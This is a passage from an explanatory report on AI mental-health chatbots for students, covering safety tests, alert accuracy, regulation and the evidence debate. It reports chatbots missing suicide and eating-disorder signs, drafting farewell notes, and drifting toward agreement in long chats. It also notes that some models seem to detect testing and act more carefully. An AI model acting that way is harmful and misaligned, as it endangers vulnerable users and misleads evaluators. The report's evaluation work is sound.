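Other tests score each message separately. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) grades how much danger each user message reveals and whether the chatbot recognised, partly recognised or missed it. A single harmful reply makes the whole conversation "red". A "green" rating means only that the scorer found no harmful reply, and the support may still have been poor.

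### The Common Sense Media assessment

Unlike those studies, the assessment that Common Sense Media and Stanford's Brainstorm Lab published in May 2026 included two chatbots that schools give their students, Alongside and Sonar. Over three and a half months, five researchers and evaluators had more than 3,100 exchanges with five apps, using test accounts with ages from 8 to 15. The exchanges covered 13 conditions, including depression, eating disorders, psychosis and suicidal thoughts. The simulated child disclosed a problem at once in some conversations and gradually in others, and sometimes took it back. Psychiatrists then reviewed all the transcripts.

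Common Sense Media rated Wysa's consumer app an "unacceptable" risk, Alongside a "low" risk and Sonar a "minimal" risk. The other two apps, Earkick and Youper, got no rating because they disappeared from app stores around the end of testing.

Wysa's consumer app missed a fairly plain case of bulimia. The tester wrote that vomiting made them feel better and later mentioned red marks on their knuckles, a known sign of self-induced vomiting. Wysa asked how they felt about the changes in their running and eating, and started its crisis procedure only when the tester named a laxative. A user who had expressed suicidal intent could leave that procedure by choosing "You misunderstood".

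When the testers simulated a crisis in Alongside and Sonar, a person phoned the test account's guardian and notified the school within 15 minutes of the first disclosure. This is the best evidence so far that either company's alert system can work. But Common Sense Media attributes the better ratings to the people behind the products rather than to better AI. It found missed warning signs in both kinds of app. Alongside's "low" rating therefore applies only where adults respond to the alerts.

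Alongside's most worrying failure was labelling at least one disclosure "Risk Level: None". The assessment's summary describes it as a disclosure of suicidal thoughts, while a later passage calls it only a "clinically significant" alert. The disclosure seems to have reached the staff dashboard, but the label would lead a busy counsellor to skip it. Alongside also failed to alert schools consistently to signs of eating disorders. The company has told Common Sense Media that it has since fixed this, but the testers have not confirmed it. Alongside also wrote to the 8-year-old at the same seventh-grade reading level as to the 15-year-old.

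If spread evenly over five apps and 13 conditions, the assessment's 3,100 exchanges come to about 48 per app and condition, enough for only a handful of conversations. The testers used three accounts for Alongside and one for each of the other apps. They don't report how many disclosures Alongside labelled correctly, so readers can't calculate an error rate. Since schools, not individuals, buy Alongside and Sonar, somebody presumably had to set up the test accounts, and the testers don't say whether the companies' staff could recognise those accounts.

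The Common Sense Media institute that ran the assessment takes money from philanthropy and industry, including makers of some of the technologies it evaluates. It says companies have no influence on what it tests or publishes. The assessment does not name these funders, so readers can't check whether any of them makes one of the five apps.

### Automated benchmarks

Automated benchmarks replace the role-player and the clinician with LLMs, one to play the user and another to judge the replies. VERA-MH, which covers only suicide risk, is among the best documented. Staff at Spring Health, which sells mental health care through employers and health plans, led its development.

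*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbots with 100 personas, 90 at low, medium or high risk of suicide and ten at no risk. Each persona has two conversations of up to 30 turns with the chatbot. A judge then answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no, about whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it directly, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and kept within the limits of what an AI should do. In May 2026 the team ran the benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4, all of which now have successors. Testing one provider's model costs about $220, which even a small company could afford after every update.

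Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, checked an earlier version of the judge against clinicians. Three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 3. On the scale used in the CAPE-II study, the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, and the judge's agreement with their majority view was 0.81.

That agreement is good overall but weaker in the most important cases, those in which clinicians saw a high potential for harm. The LLM judge caught only 77 to 85 per cent of these, depending on the model used. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between best practice and a high potential for harm. All the authors and raters worked for Spring Health, so an outside team should repeat the check.

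In half of these conversations, the judge found a high potential for harm because the chatbot never properly established whether the user was suicidal or safe. Clinicians' ratings of how openly the artificial users disclosed suicidal thoughts matched those users' instructions only 37 per cent of the time. A developer therefore can't be sure that the test includes enough guarded users, who are the hardest to detect and probably common among teenagers.

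Single scores need particularly careful interpretation. In *How We Measured the Safety of our Mental Health AI*, Mathew reports that Spring Health's own AI scored 82 out of 100, up from 76 before the company revised its procedures. The rise suggests that the benchmark can help a developer find and fix weaknesses. But Spring Health helped write the test, took it and announced the result, and the personas are public, so any developer could tune a product to them. Readers also can't tell from the score whether the AI lost points for stiff wording or for ignoring suicide plans. The VERA-MH team itself reports 20 figures per model instead of one.

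VERA-MH also scores only the text of the replies, not any alert sent to a human outside the chat. An agent that writes clumsy replies but gets an adult on the phone within 15 minutes could therefore score worse than one that writes well but alerts nobody. A school needs to test the alerts as well as the replies.

Broader tests suggest that general models are improving. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with dozens of models. Newer models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide or reinforce delusions. Most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Some replies recommended getting help but also wrote the note, so a scorer who looks only for a hotline number would pass them.

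Eating disorders seem to be a common weak point. The company mpathic had 50 clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide risk and built a second test about eating disorders. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the six models tested handled explicit suicide risk better than unclear cases. According to GeekWire, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score on suicide risk, while GPT-5.2 was best at avoiding harm but not always proactive enough. All the models did worse on eating disorders, according to a press release carried by WBOC. Wysa and Alongside also had trouble with eating disorders, so a school should ask a seller for results on that subject separately.

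### Why long conversations matter

An agent that never connects warning signs across messages would still pass a test that scores each message separately. For example, a teenager may mention a skipped lunch on Monday, a target weight on Tuesday and stomach pains on Thursday, none of which is alarming alone. Long conversations can also change how the model behaves. An agent that has agreed with a student ten times may be less likely to disagree the eleventh time. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations.

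Some harms may take longer to appear than a test lasts. *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* (Becker's Behavioral Health) describes 810 simulated conversations with nine chatbots, each lasting at most ten turns. The chatbots behaved worst with users who had signs of psychosis or mania, and best with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. The result for obsessive-compulsive disorder may be partly due to the short conversations, because reassurance feeds compulsions when it is repeated over days and weeks.

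Longer conversations do not make every model respond worse. IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'* reports that researchers in New York and London tested how five models responded to a simulated user with psychosis. 404 Media, apparently describing the same study, reports that the safer models became more cautious as the conversations went on. A developer therefore has to test its own agent in long conversations, since results for another model may be misleading.

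Even 30 turns is short compared with the months of conversation alleged in the Raine lawsuit. VERA-MH treats every conversation as the user's first, but a student can return the next day. Alongside closes the chat after 60 messages in three hours, which doesn't restrict shorter chats repeated over a term. Common Sense Media recommends that Alongside carry serious disclosures over between sessions, so that it doesn't treat a student who described delusions the day before as a new user. To check this, testers have to return to the same account over several days.

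### What a simulated failure proves

One well-documented failure proves that a product can fail in that way. A school can show the seller the transcript, ask for a fix and repeat the conversation before a student is harmed.

A simulation can't show how often chatbots fail in real use, because the testers decide what to ask. In Clark's study, the chatbots endorsed 32 per cent of deliberately bad proposals. The share of harmful replies would probably be far lower in a school where most chats are about homework and friends. A simulation also can't show any benefit, because a simulated user has no depression to relieve.

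Good results are also weaker evidence than bad ones because some recent models show signs of detecting when they are being tested, and may then respond more carefully than they would to a student. A model that fails despite clues that it is being tested is unlikely to do better with real students. Artificial users can provide such clues, and the clinicians in Bentley's study noticed that these users tended to repeat themselves. More realistic users should help. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, gave Transluce anonymised patterns from real chats to make its simulated users more lifelike.

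### How many alerts are right

Even a detector that does well in tests can produce more false alarms than correct alerts. Sensitivity is the share of students in danger whom the detector flags, and specificity is the share of students not in danger whom it does not flag. Suppose a district has 10,000 students, 200 of whom are in danger, and its detector has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 98 per cent. The detector would correctly flag 180 students and wrongly flag 196.

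| | In danger | Not in danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 196 | 376 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,604 | 9,624 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

If a detector screens 10,000 students, 200 of whom are in danger, and it finds 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others, it raises 180 correct alerts and 196 false ones. Only 48 per cent of its alerts are right, because there are 49 students not in danger for every one who is. If only 20 students were in danger, the same detector would find 18 of them and raise about 200 false alarms, so 8 per cent of its alerts would be right.

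A developer can usually make a detector more or less sensitive by changing how much evidence triggers an alert. The figures below are invented to illustrate the trade-off in the same district.

| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Found | Missed | False alarms | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts easily | 97% | 90% | 194 | 6 | 980 | 17% |
| Example above | 90% | 98% | 180 | 20 | 196 | 48% |
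| Alerts rarely | 70% | 99.5% | 140 | 60 | 49 | 74% |

A seller who boasts that three-quarters of its alerts are correct may simply have chosen the last setting, which misses 60 students in danger.

The figures are also incomplete without a time period. If 2 per cent of the students not in danger set off a false alarm each week, the district would get about 7,000 false alarms in a 36-week school year. If these were spread randomly among students, more than half of those who were never in danger would set off at least one.

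Neither Cohen's paper nor the Common Sense Media assessment gives the sensitivity or specificity of Alongside's detector. Simulated conversations could provide a first estimate. If a detector catches 90 of 100 scripted disclosures, its true sensitivity to disclosures of that kind is probably between 83 and 94 per cent. Sensitivity depends on how explicit the disclosures are, because "I want to kill myself" is much easier to catch than "everyone would be better off". To measure specificity, the developer needs thousands of ordinary messages, including ones like "this homework is killing me".

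### Nights and holidays

The daytime work in this example is manageable. At 385 students per counsellor, the district has about 26 counsellors. If each alert takes 45 minutes to check, 376 alerts take 282 hours, or about 11 hours per counsellor if the alerts are spread over a year. Ten half-hour meetings with each of the 180 students who really are in danger would add about 35 hours per counsellor.

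However, a school that is open for seven hours on 180 days is open for only 1,260 of the year's 8,760 hours, or 14 per cent. If alerts came evenly around the clock, about 320 of the 376 would arrive when the school was closed, or six a week. The real timing could be even less convenient, as Sonar told Common Sense Media that 77 per cent of its young users engage late at night or early in the morning.

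Somebody therefore has to cover the other 7,500 hours, which takes about four full-time staff if they must be awake and at work. A rota of staff on call at home costs less, but a sleeping counsellor can miss a text message, so each shift needs a second person. Districts could share a service, or the seller could provide one. The Common Sense Media assessment does not state whether any of its simulated crises took place at night or during a holiday, so the 15-minute response it reports may not apply at those times.

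The person on call can't tell which half of the alerts are false, so they have to treat each one as real until somebody has spoken to the student. To follow up, they need the student's full name, an address that is current even in the summer, phone numbers for more than one adult, and the authority to send emergency services. They also need judgement, because calling a parent at night is usually right but could be dangerous if the student is afraid of that parent.

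False alarms also cause harm. A student visited by the police after quoting a song lyric may never confide in the agent again, or in a counsellor. Staff woken by several false alarms may check the next alert more slowly, especially if it carries a label such as "Risk Level: None". A district that can't monitor alerts overnight could close the chat in the evening and show a crisis line instead, but some students would then send the same message to ChatGPT, and the school would receive no alert.

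## What regulators and lawmakers require

Under US medical device law, a company can sell schools a low-risk support agent without showing that it helps students or disclosing how many students in danger it misses, as long as the company describes it as supporting wellness. If the company says the same agent treats depression, it normally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

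### One chatbot with two descriptions

A product is a medical device in US law if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease. In 2016 Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. Whether a chatbot is a medical device could therefore depend on how the company describes it, even if its replies to a troubled student would be the same.

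| | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "Treats depression in students aged 13 to 17" | "Helps students aged 13 to 17 manage stress" |
| Status | Medical device | General wellness product, if low-risk |
| Proof FDA wants before sale | Evidence of safety and effectiveness for that use | None |
| Duty to report serious harms to FDA | Yes | FDA does not enforce one |

The FDA issued its current policy, *General Wellness* (2026), on 6 January to replace its 2019 guidance. Under the policy, claims to manage stress count as wellness claims, and a maker may mention a condition. The FDA accepts the claim that tracking sleep, work and exercise "may help living well with anxiety", but not the claim that a product helps treat an anxiety disorder. The agency warns that coming under the policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

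FDA decides whether a product is low-risk by asking whether it is invasive, is implanted, or uses a technology that could endanger people without specific controls. A chatbot that might encourage self-harm could arguably count as such a technology, but FDA's examples of risky products are physical, such as sunlamps, lasers and implants.

An agent that alerts staff is harder to classify than one that only teaches breathing exercises. In the same guidance, FDA denies wellness status to products that screen for a disease or whose alerts call for specific clinical action. That passage concerns sensors that estimate measures such as blood pressure, so a seller could argue it does not cover chatbots. Still, Alongside asks some students a standard set of suicide-risk questions and sends the answers to school staff, which looks a lot like screening.

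FDA also expects a wellness product's advertising to stay within its stated use. TimelyCare describes Alongside as everyday support. But Alongside announced that a quarter of students with clinically significant anxiety no longer met diagnostic criteria, which comes close to claiming that the product treats anxiety.

Speakers disagreed about this boundary at a public hearing of the FDA's outside advisers, according to the agency's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research called the distinction flawed because vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. Thomas Hull, whose company Slingshot AI makes the wellness app Ash, argued that existing rules already address the main risks of such products. His argument is more persuasive when an adult downloads an app after a bad week than when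 a school gives an agent to all its students, because some of them will be ill however the agent is labeled.

### Device classes and planned changes

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, mostly need no review before sale. Class II devices must also meet "special controls", which are requirements written for that type of device. Their makers usually file a 510(k), a submission showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, carry the highest risk, and each maker has to prove its own device safe and effective.

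A new type of device goes into Class III by default because it has no equivalent on the market. Under the De Novo route, the maker of a low- or moderate-risk device can ask FDA to put it in Class I or II instead. If FDA agrees, it sets the controls for that type of device, and later makers can base a 510(k) on the first one. The first authorised LLM agent for depression could therefore set the standard of evidence for later ones.

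The De Novo route has led to a trial in children before. FDA used it in 2020 to authorise EndeavorRx, a video game that treats attention problems in children aged 8 to 12 with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Its maker had compared the game with a word game in a randomised trial of 348 children. But Michael Abrams of the campaign group Public Citizen told the hearing that FDA had cleared digital devices on limited evidence.

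LLM agents pose an additional problem because their makers keep changing the underlying model. A predetermined change control plan, which FDA reviews with the original application, lets a maker get certain changes approved in advance. In the plan, the maker describes each change, the tests it will run and the results the device must achieve, and assesses the risks. The maker of a support agent might propose to replace its LLM whenever the new version catches at least 95 per cent of a fixed set of simulated disclosures without raising more false alarms than the old one. If the new version passed, the maker could release it without a new application. Offering the agent to a younger age group would be a new use and fall outside such a plan.

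### The FDA committee's advice on children

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. The FDA asked the committee to consider a hypothetical LLM therapist that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy. The committee's advice concerned medical devices, not wellness products, and does not bind the FDA.

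The FDA's minutes report support for "robust comparators beyond wait-list controls" in evidence gathered before sale. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) says more mildly that waitlists "may not be ideal". Committee members also wanted trials to exclude as few people as possible, measure patients' daily functioning in addition to their PHQ-9 scores, and report how often the device misses a safety problem. Testing would proceed in steps, beginning under a clinician's oversight. Most trials of LLM agents so far would fall short on at least one of these points. Kai's trial, for example, compared it with group therapy but excluded people who were acutely suicidal or already in treatment.

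The committee wanted makers to monitor the device after release for declining performance, overuse and gradual expansion into untested uses. Clinicians and patients would need a clear way to report adverse events. Doctors would examine patients before prescribing the device and agree on a plan with them in case their symptoms got worse.

The committee was much less comfortable with agents available without a prescription. It would consider them only for mild depression that a clinician had already diagnosed, and it wanted evidence as strong as it expected for supervised use. Members judged that current AI could not reliably diagnose people by itself, because diagnosis requires ruling out other illnesses and detecting suicidal thoughts.

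FDA then asked whether the answers would change for people aged 21 and under. The committee wanted a "much higher evidentiary bar", including large, well-controlled trials in young people, conducted with specialists in youth mental health. It also wanted continuous clinician oversight, strict limits on use, and devices developed separately for each age group. Members acknowledged that young people badly need better access to care, and that an agent could offer coping tools to those who face stigma or whose parents resist treatment. But they were very uncomfortable letting young people use such a device without a prescription or supervision.

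Most American undergraduates are 21 or younger, so they would also be in the age group for which the committee wanted extra evidence, even though researchers usually count them as adults.

Nicholas Jacobson, whose team developed Therabot, warned the committee against rigid rules tied to single diagnoses or prescriptions, partly because people already use general chatbots without any regulation. A very demanding standard could leave students with nothing better than ChatGPT. This risk is a reason to make good trials quicker and cheaper, but it doesn't show that an untested agent is the better choice.

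### What FDA has done since

*Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026) found no generative AI product for a mental health condition among the 1,614 authorised AI devices it checked on 29 September. The article is on the website of veisund, a wellness app, but FDA's director of devices had also told the committee that there were none. In July 2026, FDA cleared Motivista, a prescription app for schizophrenia, but it is not a conversational AI.

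One generative AI therapist is nevertheless on sale with the FDA's agreement. The agency's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* lets selected companies offer a device before authorisation while they collect data on patient outcomes. Clinicians must supervise the treatment, the device must not pose a potential for serious risk, and the FDA expects the company to apply for authorisation later. MedTech Dive reports that the pilot has admitted Limbic, whose AI voice agent, Unpacked, delivers CBT by telephone, and SonderMind, which offers an app for anxiety and depression. Neither serves minors under the pilot. *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot*, in Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that SonderMind's app is for people aged 22 and over and Limbic's service is for patients on Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older Americans.

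Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026), an article by a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, describes the published evidence on Limbic's technology. Researchers randomised 227 volunteers to one session with a human therapist, an LLM, or the same kind of LLM inside Limbic's software, which checks messages in both directions. Clinicians who did not know which was which gave Limbic's version an average competence score of 4.5, compared with 3.2 for the plain LLM, and also rated it above the human therapists. Limbic's software also narrowed the differences in performance between the four LLMs tested, which could support a change control plan. But the clinicians rated how competent a single session looked, not whether anyone got better, and the volunteers had reported no risk of self-harm.

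The detector that screens users' messages for suicidal thoughts and danger to others had an F1 score of 0.69. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of alerts that are right:

F1 = 2 × sensitivity × share right / (sensitivity + share right)

A school cannot judge a detector from its F1 score alone. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the dangerous messages, with 56 per cent of its alerts right, has an F1 score of 0.69. One that catches 56 per cent of the messages, with 90 per cent of its alerts right, has the same score but would miss more than four times as many dangerous messages.

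FDA is also considering how to assess generative AI devices. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper with 26 questions (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). One idea is a "competency-based approach" inspired by how authorities assess human clinicians (RAPS, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). Innolitics adds that FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. For a school product, that would mean discovering some of the harms after students had started using it. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, according to the FDA page that introduces it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Comments were due by 19 October.

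### State laws on AI therapy and chatbots

American states can restrict a support agent even when FDA doesn't regulate it. Four states took different approaches in 2025.

Nevada's Assembly Bill 406 bars public schools from using AI to perform the mental health duties of school counsellors, psychologists and social workers. Staff may still use AI for administrative work. An agent that teaches a breathing exercise is probably not performing those duties, but one that questions a student about suicidal thoughts and writes a safety plan comes much closer to doing so. The legislature holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so its next regular chance to amend the law is in 2027.

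Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act bans companies from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Even a licensed therapist may not let AI communicate therapeutically with a client or make independent treatment decisions. Fines run up to $10,000 per violation. The act exempts self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy, so a product's legal status again depends heavily on how its seller describes it. It makes no exception for products with good evidence, so even an agent with excellent trial results in teenagers could not legally offer them therapy on its own.

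Utah's House Bill 452 allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI and bars suppliers from selling users' identifiable health information. A supplier accused of practising therapy without a licence has a defence if it has filed and followed a detailed safety policy. The policy must require the supplier to involve licensed therapists in development and to test the chatbot before release and regularly afterwards. The tests must aim to ensure that the chatbot poses no greater risk to users than therapy with a licensed human. This safety standard is demanding if applied seriously, but it does not require the chatbot to help users.

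California's Senate Bill 243 has applied since January 2026 to "companion chatbots", which can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. A friendly agent that students return to every week may qualify, although a seller could argue that teaching skills is a different purpose. Operators must have a published procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. When they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many crisis service referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. One user may account for several referrals, and the count will leave out users whose distress the chatbot missed.

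These laws are new and likely to change, so a district should ask its lawyers for the current text before signing a contract.

### Student records and parents' consent

Three federal privacy laws affect what a school must do before students use an agent. Under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), a school normally needs a parent's consent to share a student's records. It can share them with a company without consent if the company does work that school employees would otherwise do and the school directly controls how the company uses the records. A Nevada school that relies on this exception must therefore explain that the agent does employees' work but not the mental health work of a counsellor.

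FERPA allows a school to share information in a health or safety emergency, for example by giving it to the police after an alert. It also generally lets parents of students under 18 inspect education records. Chats that a company stores for the school may count as education records, which is a serious problem for a student who has written about being afraid of a parent. The school should settle who can read chats before it promises students any privacy.

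The Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment covers surveys about sensitive subjects, including students' mental or psychological problems. Schools need parents' written consent if the survey is compulsory and the US Department of Education pays for it. For most other such surveys, they must tell parents and let them opt out. A district that uses an agent's mental health questionnaire to learn how its students are doing, as Corsicana has, needs to consider this law as well as FERPA.

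The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires companies that collect data online from children under 13 to get verifiable consent from a parent. The Federal Trade Commission has allowed schools to consent for parents when a company uses the data only for education. A chat about a family argument may not count as education, so asking parents directly is safer. Companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the amended rules, which forbid keeping children's data indefinitely and require separate consent for many disclosures to third parties.

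A signed consent form shows that a parent agreed to the use of the agent or the data, but it gives the school no evidence that the agent works. A parent also can't weigh the benefits against the risks if the seller has never measured them.

### Medical and AI rules in the EU

The European Union also uses the maker's stated purpose to decide whether a product is a medical device. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa, and goes into a higher class if a wrong decision could cause death or serious deterioration in health. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess such devices before sale. The maker must also provide clinical evidence suited to the intended patients, although it can sometimes rely on studies of an equivalent device. A product for depressed 14-year-olds, for example, should have evidence relevant to that age.

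The EU's AI Act adds duties based on how people use the AI. Since August 2026, providers have had to ensure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. The Act also treats AI medical devices that need outside assessment as high-risk and sets requirements for their risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. These requirements were due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year.

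The Act also bans AI in schools from inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban may therefore cover an agent that judges a student's mood from their voice, but it doesn't cover one that only reads typed messages. None of these AI Act duties requires evidence that a wellness chatbot improves students' mental health.

### British rules and NICE's assessments

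In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) decides whether a product is a medical device based on its intended purpose and what it does. The agency last updated its *Digital mental health technology qualification and classification* (2026) in July. According to an MHRA press release, makers certify low-risk Class I devices themselves, while higher classes need an outside assessment. Britain still uses older classification rules than the EU, so an agent that needs outside assessment in France may not need it in England.

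A separate body, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), advises the National Health Service on which treatments to use. Under its evidence standards framework, products with riskier functions need stronger evidence. A product that treats a condition should have good studies comparing it with a relevant alternative, whereas one that only provides information needs less evidence. The framework is voluntary, and a school can buy an agent that NICE has never examined.

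In 2023 NICE also assessed guided digital CBT for people aged 5 to 18 with mild to moderate anxiety or low mood. It allowed the health service to use four programmes, including a game called Lumi Nova, while their makers collected more evidence. These programmes had human support and were not LLM agents, so a seller cannot use the decision as approval of a chatbot that students use alone. The decision does show that a public body can give children early access to a product without treating the evidence as complete.

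Britain is still working out how to assess mental health AI. On 23 November 2026, MHRA and NICE opened a programme in which regulators and developers will study the problem together. MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) notes that some chatbots may be subject to medical device rules while others are not. The wider project will continue until autumn 2028, according to MHRA's *Digital mental health technology*.

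A national commission has also recommended staged authorisation for new medical AI. *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* explains that developers would first deploy a model under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation once it had performed well. The government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026).

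### Utah's acne pilot

Utah is already trying a staged approach to AI prescribing. In a state-approved pilot that began on 5 October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatment to new patients without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

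Human review decreases as the number of patients grows. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. For the next 400, physicians review decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample. If reviewers found no serious errors, the upper limit on the true rate, by the rule of three, would be about 3 per cent after 100 patients and 0.6 per cent after 500.

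At Sonar, a person approves and sends every message, as in the pilot's first stage. In the Therabot trial, staff read every reply after the user had received it, as in the second stage. A developer could start with human approval of every message and relax this only when the record justified it. This approach would also produce the error counts that sellers now rarely publish.

The comparison is limited because an acne patient needs one decision from a short list, whereas a student's conversation can turn to any subject. The most dangerous disclosures are also rare, so reviewers might not see one among the first 500 students. Physicians in the pilot review whether a prescription is appropriate, not whether the patient's skin improves, so a staged release of a support agent would still need a trial to show benefit.

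### Where the law requires proof in minors

Medical device law comes closest to requiring proof that an agent helps minors, but only if the maker says the agent treats or prevents an illness in them.

| Rule | Proof of benefit in minors |
|---|---|
| FDA device authorisation | Yes in principle, if the maker intends the device to treat minors |
| FDA wellness policy | No |
| FDA's TEMPO pilot | No; the two mental health products are for adults |
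| Nevada and Illinois limits on AI | No; they restrict what AI may do |
| Utah and California chatbot laws | No; they cover disclosure, privacy and safety |
| US student privacy laws | No; they cover records, surveys and consent |
| UK and EU device rules | Clinical evidence suited to the intended users, if the product has a medical purpose |
| NICE's framework | Expected for products that treat minors, but voluntary |
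| EU AI Act | No |

Some US federal grants require evidence under the Every Student Succeeds Act (ESSA), but evidence of better attendance can satisfy that requirement. A maker can therefore usually avoid a trial in teenagers by selling its agent as wellness support. Unless the school requires a trial before buying, there may never be one.

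## How much proof to ask for before minors get access

The law mostly lets schools decide how much proof to require before giving minors a support agent. Some advisers would have schools wait for trials in minors, others would allow monitored use now, and others would keep a human between the AI and the student. Most people in this debate have reservations about their own position, and several combine ideas from more than one position.

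### Waiting for trials in minors

Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research, who comes closest to the strictest view, urged the FDA to require randomised trials for any AI tool positioned as a mental health intervention, according to UNC Media Hub's *The hidden dangers of AI therapy for teens*. In *Testimony of Dr. Diana Zuckerman at the FDA Advisory Committee*, she accepted that many people can't afford therapy but denied that "anything is better than nothing".

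There are good reasons to wait for proof before giving minors access. Adult results transfer poorly to 12-year-olds, and the MYRIAD mindfulness lessons looked sensible until researchers tested them. Makers also have the most reason to pay for a trial before schools buy their products. Even experts struggle to say what proof would be enough for children. Law360 reports that an FDA advisory panel sat in silence when the agency asked about a chatbot that doctors could prescribe to depressed children. "Our committee is so concerned that we don't know what to ..." said its chair, Ami Bhatt.

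Professional bodies mostly ask for less than Zuckerman does. The American Medical Association wants FDA review for tools that cross into diagnosis or treatment. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) calls randomised trials "necessary" but recommends matching the research to each product's intended use and risk. It also calls for independent audits before companies release any AI model meant for wellness or mental health support, and independent testing of AI systems that children can use. The American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry's *Policy Statement on the Role of AI* (2026) asks for rigorous testing in varied real-world settings. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *How do teens use AI?* sets no rule for schools but concludes that there is too little evidence to say definitively whether generative chatbots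 help young people's mental health.

### Allowing monitored use now

Supporters of monitored use point to the shortage of school staff. In 2019, more than 14 million American pupils attended schools with no counsellor, nurse, psychologist or social worker, according to a report cited in Edutopia's *Schools Try AI as Student Mental Health Needs Surge* (2025). Margie Boulware, the Corsicana administrator, told KQED that she could never have found the resources to provide what Alongside does. In *AI Can Be A Bridge To Care*, MacPhee and Sgaier argue that it is worth asking when AI could lead young people to human help, because they already use it. MacPhee heads the Jed Foundation, which works on young people's mental health, and Sgaier heads the company Surgo Health.

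Students already confide in general chatbots, which Common Sense Media rates an "unacceptable" risk for teenagers' mental health support. An agent that alerts adults could make the same conversations safer. The American Psychological Association acknowledges that some young people may have no other private outlet, for example because their home is unsafe. The Kai trial with young adults gives some reason to expect a benefit for older teenagers. A district that buys an agent today has little to rely on except adult evidence and uncontrolled results from the agent's maker, though few supporters argue outright that adult evidence is enough.

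In the RAND podcast *Youth Are Using Chatbots as Therapists. What Are the Risks?* (2026), RAND's Ryan McBain hopes for a "middle path." McBain doubts the wisdom of Illinois's ban because AI could show large benefits within a few years and the ban can't stop a teenager at home from asking ChatGPT about a fight at school. But McBain also wants clinical trials for anything advertised as helping mental health. An earlier McBain commentary, excerpted by the UCLA Center for Mental Health in Schools (2026), calls for large trials in teenagers that test chatbots both alone and as an addition to human therapy.

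John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist, submitted the *Written Statement of John Torous MD MBI* (2025) to a House hearing on chatbots. He has also called for high-quality research and for incentives to make products safe and effective. These calls don't settle what a school should do until the research exists.

### Keeping a human in between

Sonar already keeps a human between the AI and the student, as its chief executive, Drew Barvir, stressed to TechInformed. A coach can stop a harmful reply before the student reads it, and is accountable for what they send. The arrangement also costs less than it sounds, at $20,000 to $30,000 a year according to Edutopia.

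Having a person send the replies makes a harmful one less likely but does not show that the service helps anyone. Sonar says it is running randomised trials, which could show that. The conversations may still cause some harm. Sonar's coaches write under the name Sonny, and one 17-year-old, who can become obsessive about a situation and worries about annoying friends, said, "I don't feel like I'm annoying Sonny." This patience may be comforting, but it could also let seeking reassurance become a habit. Busy coaches may also approve the software's suggestions without checking them carefully.

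A still more cautious option is to keep AI away from students. Lenny Learning drafts lessons and exercises for school staff and costs $4,975 a year for a whole school. Brytnee Peacock, a school psychologist in California, told Edutopia that preparing a group programme now takes an hour and a half instead of 16 hours. This is one user's estimate, but a school needs far less proof for such a tool because staff can check each draft before a child sees it.

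### Does an agent relieve the shortage?

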